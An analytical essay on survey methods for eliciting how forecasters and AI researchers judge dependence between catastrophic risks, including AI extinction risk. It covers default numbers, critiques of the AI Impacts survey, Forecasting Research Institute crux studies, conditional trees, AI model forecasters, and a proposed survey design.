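People can also answer a question they have no view on by choosing a familiar number. In some of the 2003 experiments that Ding and Feldman repeated, participants answered questions they could know almost nothing about, such as whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the following week. When the wording suggested a yes or a no, 19% answered exactly one-half. When it brought all the options to mind, 49% gave exactly an equal share, such as one in seven. These answers are sensible but contain no information about the weather.

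Respondents may use 5% as a familiar number for any event that sounds unlikely but not impossible. Suppose someone gives 5% to each of two catastrophes and 5% to at least one of them happening. Taken literally, these answers mean that the second catastrophe is certain if the first happens, but the respondent may have just given the same default number three times.

Asking the same question a month later may not show whether an answer of 5% reflects a real belief, because a habit of answering 5% may be just as stable. A better test is to change something in the question that should affect the answer. People with settled views should give different probabilities for the next ten years and the next hundred, and a much higher probability for the second catastrophe if the first has already happened. People without settled views may say 5% again, or switch to another familiar number such as 50%.

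The clearest sign of unsettled views in these surveys is the drop in college graduates' answers from 5% to 1 in 15 million. AI researchers might be different, and AI Impacts has some evidence on this from asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little", the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

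The median stays at 5% without the worried specialists, so AI Impacts is right that they didn't produce the headline figure by answering the survey in large numbers. But people who could barely remember considering the subject had the same median. A brief look at the question may be enough to reach the same conclusion as long study, or both groups may say 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". Medians of round numbers are too coarse to distinguish between these explanations.

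The published answers might be enough to test whether unformed views cause the gaps. If so, researchers who have thought little about the subject should choose 5%, 10% and 50% more often than other respondents, and the difference between their answers to the general question and the one about control should be larger. If the gaps are just as large among the 10% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject, lack of thought is a poor explanation.

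### Whether the survey favors existential risk

Some AI researchers object to the AI Impacts questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who declined to take part, says that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Some questions require respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, and he argues that almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen.

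Asking about extinction may well make it seem more likely. But in 2023 the mean answer was the lowest of the four on the question that assumed high-level machine intelligence, so that assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the answers. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before seeing any mention of extinction in the survey.

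Van Erven's complaint is reasonable, since a vague question leaves people free to imagine different events. But more specific questions could produce more alarming results. The control question comes closest to naming a mechanism, and it got the highest answers. If support theory is right, a survey that described several mechanisms in detail would get even higher answers.

Katja Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't show whether the wording affects the numbers.

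Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspects that it attracts junior researchers and people who are keen to be heard. If so, every answer could be too high or too low. But this wouldn't explain why one wording got higher answers than another, because AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random among the people who responded.

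## Asking forecasters about dependence directly

Gaps between totals and parts have many possible causes, so they are weak evidence of what anyone believes about dependence. Researchers can also ask people directly how they think two risks are related. Analysts in other fields have long done this, because they often need to know how uncertain quantities vary together and have no data on it. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the methods.

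### Ways of asking

Take two risks of 10% each. A respondent might consider them independent, or believe in a shared driver that has a 20% chance of occurring and gives each risk a 50% chance if it does. These are the right answers in each case:

| Question | Independent | Shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the second catastrophe if the first happens? | 10% | 50% |
| How likely are both? | 1% | 5% |
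| What is the correlation between them, from −1 to 1? | 0 | 0.44 |
| How likely is each with the driver, and without it? | 10% and 10% | 50% and 0% |

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six methods in two experiments. Business students judged the relationship between pairs of variables, such as height and weight, or a stock and a market index, and the researchers checked the answers against data. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate method. The students also found it the least difficult, and it didn't tend to produce inconsistent answers. Conditional probabilities came fourth in accuracy and were among the worst for coherence, according to Werner and colleagues.

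This ranking may not carry over to catastrophes. Everyone has seen many tall and short people, but nobody has seen a series of AI catastrophes. There is also a mathematical problem. For two events,

correlation = (P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)) / √(P(A) × P(not A) × P(B) × P(not B))

If one catastrophe has a probability of 1% and another 20%, the correlation between them can't be higher than about 0.2, even if the rarer one never happens without the other. A forecaster who believes this would have to give a correlation of about 0.2, which sounds like a weak link. The same forecaster would answer 100% if asked how likely the more common catastrophe is if the rarer one happens.

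Conditional questions can also produce inconsistent answers when forecasters confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A, an error psychologists call confusion of the inverse. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to an AI-designed pandemic and 10% to a war between major powers, and expects half of such pandemics to occur in futures with a war. The chance of both is then 1%, so a war is 50% likely given a pandemic, but a pandemic is only 10% likely given a war. If the forecaster mistakenly answers 50% when asked how likely a pandemic is given a war, that implies a 5% chance of both, which is impossible if the pandemic has only a 2% chance of happening at all.

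Moskowitz and Sarin had similar trouble with conditional probabilities in a 1983 study that Werner and colleagues cite, but their experts did much better with a table of joint probabilities. For two catastrophes, such a table has four entries: both, only the first, only the second, and neither. The table could introduce a different error, though, if people start from an even split across the four entries. Someone who considers two 10% risks independent should enter 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. With a 25% weight on an even split, as in the earlier calculation for the Delphi study, the entries become 7%, 13%, 13% and 67%. Each risk then has a 20% chance overall but a 35% chance if the other happens, so the table shows positive dependence that the person doesn't believe in.

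Each method has its own faults, so it makes sense to use several. Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's results from different methods can improve accuracy. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding experts helps too, although each further expert or method helps less than the one before.

Researchers can avoid questions about pairs of risks by asking about each risk under several scenarios, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did in Wave 9. But this method only detects dependence that comes from the factor they chose to vary across the scenarios.

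The wording of all these questions may also affect forecasters' answers. Werner and colleagues found too little research on framing in questions about dependence to draw general conclusions.

### What would change forecasters' minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 skeptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, and asked them many conditional questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. It defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1% at the start and 0.12% after eight weeks of reading and debate. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%.

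The participants were looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. Most of these questions concerned events that might happen by 2030. For each one, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of an AI catastrophe if it happens. The researchers then calculated the probability of a catastrophe if the event doesn't happen.

For example, a participant with the alias Yael gave AI catastrophe a 22.9% chance. This would rise to 30.5% if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yael gave that finding a 31.5% chance, so the probability x without it must satisfy:

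31.5% × 30.5% + 68.5% × x = 22.9%, so x = 19.4%

This means participants answer one fewer question, but it removes a check on coherence, because nobody knows whether Yael would have said 19.4% if asked.

The median probabilities of an AI catastrophe for some of the events were:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
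| War between major powers | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find the abilities described above | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 25% | 25% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

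War is the clearest case of one disaster linked to another. The concerned group's median probability of AI catastrophe is 2.1 times as high with a war as without one, a difference of 21 percentage points. The skeptics' median is 1.7 times as high, a difference of 0.08 percentage points. So the two groups seem to link war and AI catastrophe about equally strongly in relative terms, even though they disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

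Elsewhere, the skeptics and the concerned group link AI catastrophe to different things. Many skeptics thought that killing every human would be very hard, so news of more lethal technology would roughly quadruple their median forecast. It wouldn't change the concerned group's median. Each group would also learn most from its own side changing its mind. A change in a superforecaster's opinion would suggest that new evidence had turned up, which is enough to create dependence even though the opinion can't cause a catastrophe.

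The evaluators' finding hardly changes the concerned group's median, but some members would be more worried because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner, and others would be less worried because people had tested the systems well enough to catch the problem. The median can therefore barely change even when some people's beliefs imply positive dependence and others' imply negative dependence.

The word "if" was also ambiguous. Participants could consider only the effect of the event itself, or everything they would learn about the world from it. For instance, strict AI laws might reduce the risk, but governments might have passed them because something alarming had happened first. Rosenberg and colleagues believe, based on participants' written reasons, that most took the broader view. That view is the right one for measuring dependence, but the resulting answers don't show whether the laws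 would reduce the risk.

The answers were also unstable. Participants considered most events for about ten minutes and a few for about an hour. Both versions asked whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents. In the quick version, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In the longer version, the figures were 17% and 23%, so the dependence had changed from positive to negative. However, the details of the question may also have changed, and a median of eleven people can shift easily.

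No crux was expected to bring the groups much closer together. Whether evaluators would find the dangerous abilities was among the best cruxes, but for a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about one point on average. This is partly arithmetic. A skeptic at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The skeptics' median would rise tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but they gave that finding only a 1% chance. The expected change in a forecast can therefore be small even when the forecast depends strongly on the crux.

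The researchers asked about each event separately, so the answers can't show the combined effect of a war and an alarming evaluation. The concerned group might consider the two together far worse than either alone, or might think both would result from the same arms race, so the second would add little to the risk.

### Conditional trees

A method from the same institute can represent such combinations. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. These could include events that become plausible only after an earlier event has happened. The result is a branching diagram in which the probability at each point assumes everything that led to it. The probabilities in Carlsmith's argument work the same way, but the tree also includes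 the branches where an event does not happen.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions and asked eight forecasters how each answer would change their estimates. They scored the questions by the expected change, which is large only if an event is both fairly likely and important. Questions about events by 2030 scored nine times higher on average than popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The highest-scoring question in the comparison was about AI causing many deaths and the response to them being ineffectual. Its score was only about 6% of the score for knowing whether AI would cause extinction. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while experts also valued questions about whether developers had made AI safe.

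These trees all end with extinction from AI, so they show which events forecasters link to that one risk. To study dependence between risks, researchers would need to add a second outcome to each tree, such as a nuclear war, and look for events that change the probabilities of both.

Eight forecasters is a small group, and including more endings would add work to a method that McCaslin and colleagues already consider labor-intensive. They suggest using AI models for some of the work.

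### AI models as forecasters

AI models don't get tired of long questionnaires. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and picks its own sources, and the forecasts run weekly. A catastrophe again means the death of at least a tenth of humanity. On September 10, 2026, the forecasts were:

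| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause | AI figure divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 25% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

The AI figure is always below the total, so these forecasts pass the test that the AI Impacts answers about loss of control failed. The test is easy, because "any cause" plainly includes AI. Asking for the chance of a catastrophe not caused by AI would reveal much more. If the figures for 2100 came from a single model, an answer of 6.7% from that model would imply that AI and non-AI catastrophes never occur in the same future. An answer of 7.6% would imply independence, and anything higher would imply positive dependence.

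AIRO does include conditional forecasts about AI progress. Each model predicts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability, six months ahead, then forecasts the risks again for different scores. When each model assumes a score that it considers only 25% likely to be exceeded, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. So in these forecasts, faster AI progress raises the risk. The effect is much smaller than the gap between the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid progress, but six months of faster-than-expected progress is also a much smaller difference in progress.

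The models also forecast the risks assuming a score above their median prediction, and then assuming one below it. Each case has a 50% chance by the model's own estimate, so a coherent model's two answers should average to its overall forecast. Asking the same questions about epidemics and cyberattacks, which AIRO also covers, would show whether the models forecast that faster progress would raise several risks together.

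It is still uncertain whether AI models understand conditional questions well enough. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the models of the time did significantly worse, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the concept. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess whether the models were better or worse than an average smart person, but hoped to have a better measure within a few months.

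Conditional forecasts are hard to score, because a forecast about what follows from a war can be checked only if there is a war. The institute is getting around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. They can then compare a model's forecasts with many versions of the same history.

Good conditional forecasts could still produce a poor estimate of total risk. Alexander points out that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous math problems, that year. A model that gives the right level of risk if progress is rapid, but too low a probability of rapid progress, will underestimate the total risk.

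AI models may also repeat what people have written. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models the general extinction question from AI Impacts. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of AI researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk doubts that their answers are independent judgments.

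Kauk used only one wording and suggests trying others. An obvious choice is the AI Impacts question about loss of control. In 88% of the models' answers, this was the most likely cause, so a coherent model should give it a probability close to, but no higher than, its general answer. Unlike a person, a model can answer each question in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other. The researcher would have to repeat each question several times, because nearly half of the variation in single answers came from differences between identical runs.

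### A survey to separate the explanations

A survey of people could combine these methods. It might ask about disasters by the end of 2035 in which AI causes at least 1,000 deaths. These are far less deadly than extinction, so their probabilities should be large enough that rounding matters less, and everyone will eventually learn whether they happened. The survey would divide them into deliberate disasters, which somebody used AI to cause, and unintended ones, which nobody meant to happen. Each disaster would be of exactly one kind, but both kinds could happen by the deadline.

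1. Respondents give the probability of each kind. Half of them, chosen at random, see a longer list that also splits each kind into three narrower causes, and they give a probability for each of those too.
2. They give the probability of at least one disaster of either kind.
3. They imagine learning that a deliberate disaster will happen by 2035, and give the probability of an unintended one. Then they do the reverse. The instructions tell them to consider everything that the news would reveal about the world.
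4. Two weeks later they answer again without seeing their earlier answers. This time they say in how many of 1,000 equally likely futures each thing happens. Half of the respondents get the two wordings in the opposite order, so that any news in between affects both equally.

The answers give three separate estimates of the chance that both kinds happen: one from the total and one from each conditional probability. Here are invented answers from three respondents:

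| | Linked | Separate | No settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate disaster | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| Unintended disaster | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| At least one | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Unintended, if deliberate | 25% | 6% | 20% |
| Deliberate, if unintended | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| *Both, from the total* | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| *Both, from "unintended, if deliberate"* | 3% | 0.7% | 2% |
| *Both, from "deliberate, if unintended"* | 3% | 0.7% | 1% |

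If respondents treat the risks as linked, their three estimates should agree and be higher than the product of the two probabilities. If they treat the risks as independent, the estimates should agree and roughly equal that product. In both cases, the longer list of causes should leave the total unchanged, and the second set of answers should match the first apart from rounding. People with no settled view may seem to believe in dependence if judged by any one question, as the third respondent does, but their three estimates will conflict. Their answers should also change with the new wording, and naming more causes will probably raise their totals.

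Real respondents will often fall somewhere in between. Someone might firmly believe that the risks are linked and still give a higher total after reading the longer list. The repeated answers show how much each person's numbers vary anyway. If the three estimates differ by no more than that, the person may well have a coherent view but be imprecise about it.

The researchers should do these calculations for each person before summarizing the group, so that the pattern can't come from taking medians or from disagreement between people. Measuring the effect of the longer list is harder because it requires comparing two groups. If the answers vary as much as those to the general AI Impacts question in 2023, the survey would need about 330 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise in the mean total. AI Impacts has reached enough researchers for that, but a panel of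 a few hundred experts would have to rely mainly on comparing answers from the same person.
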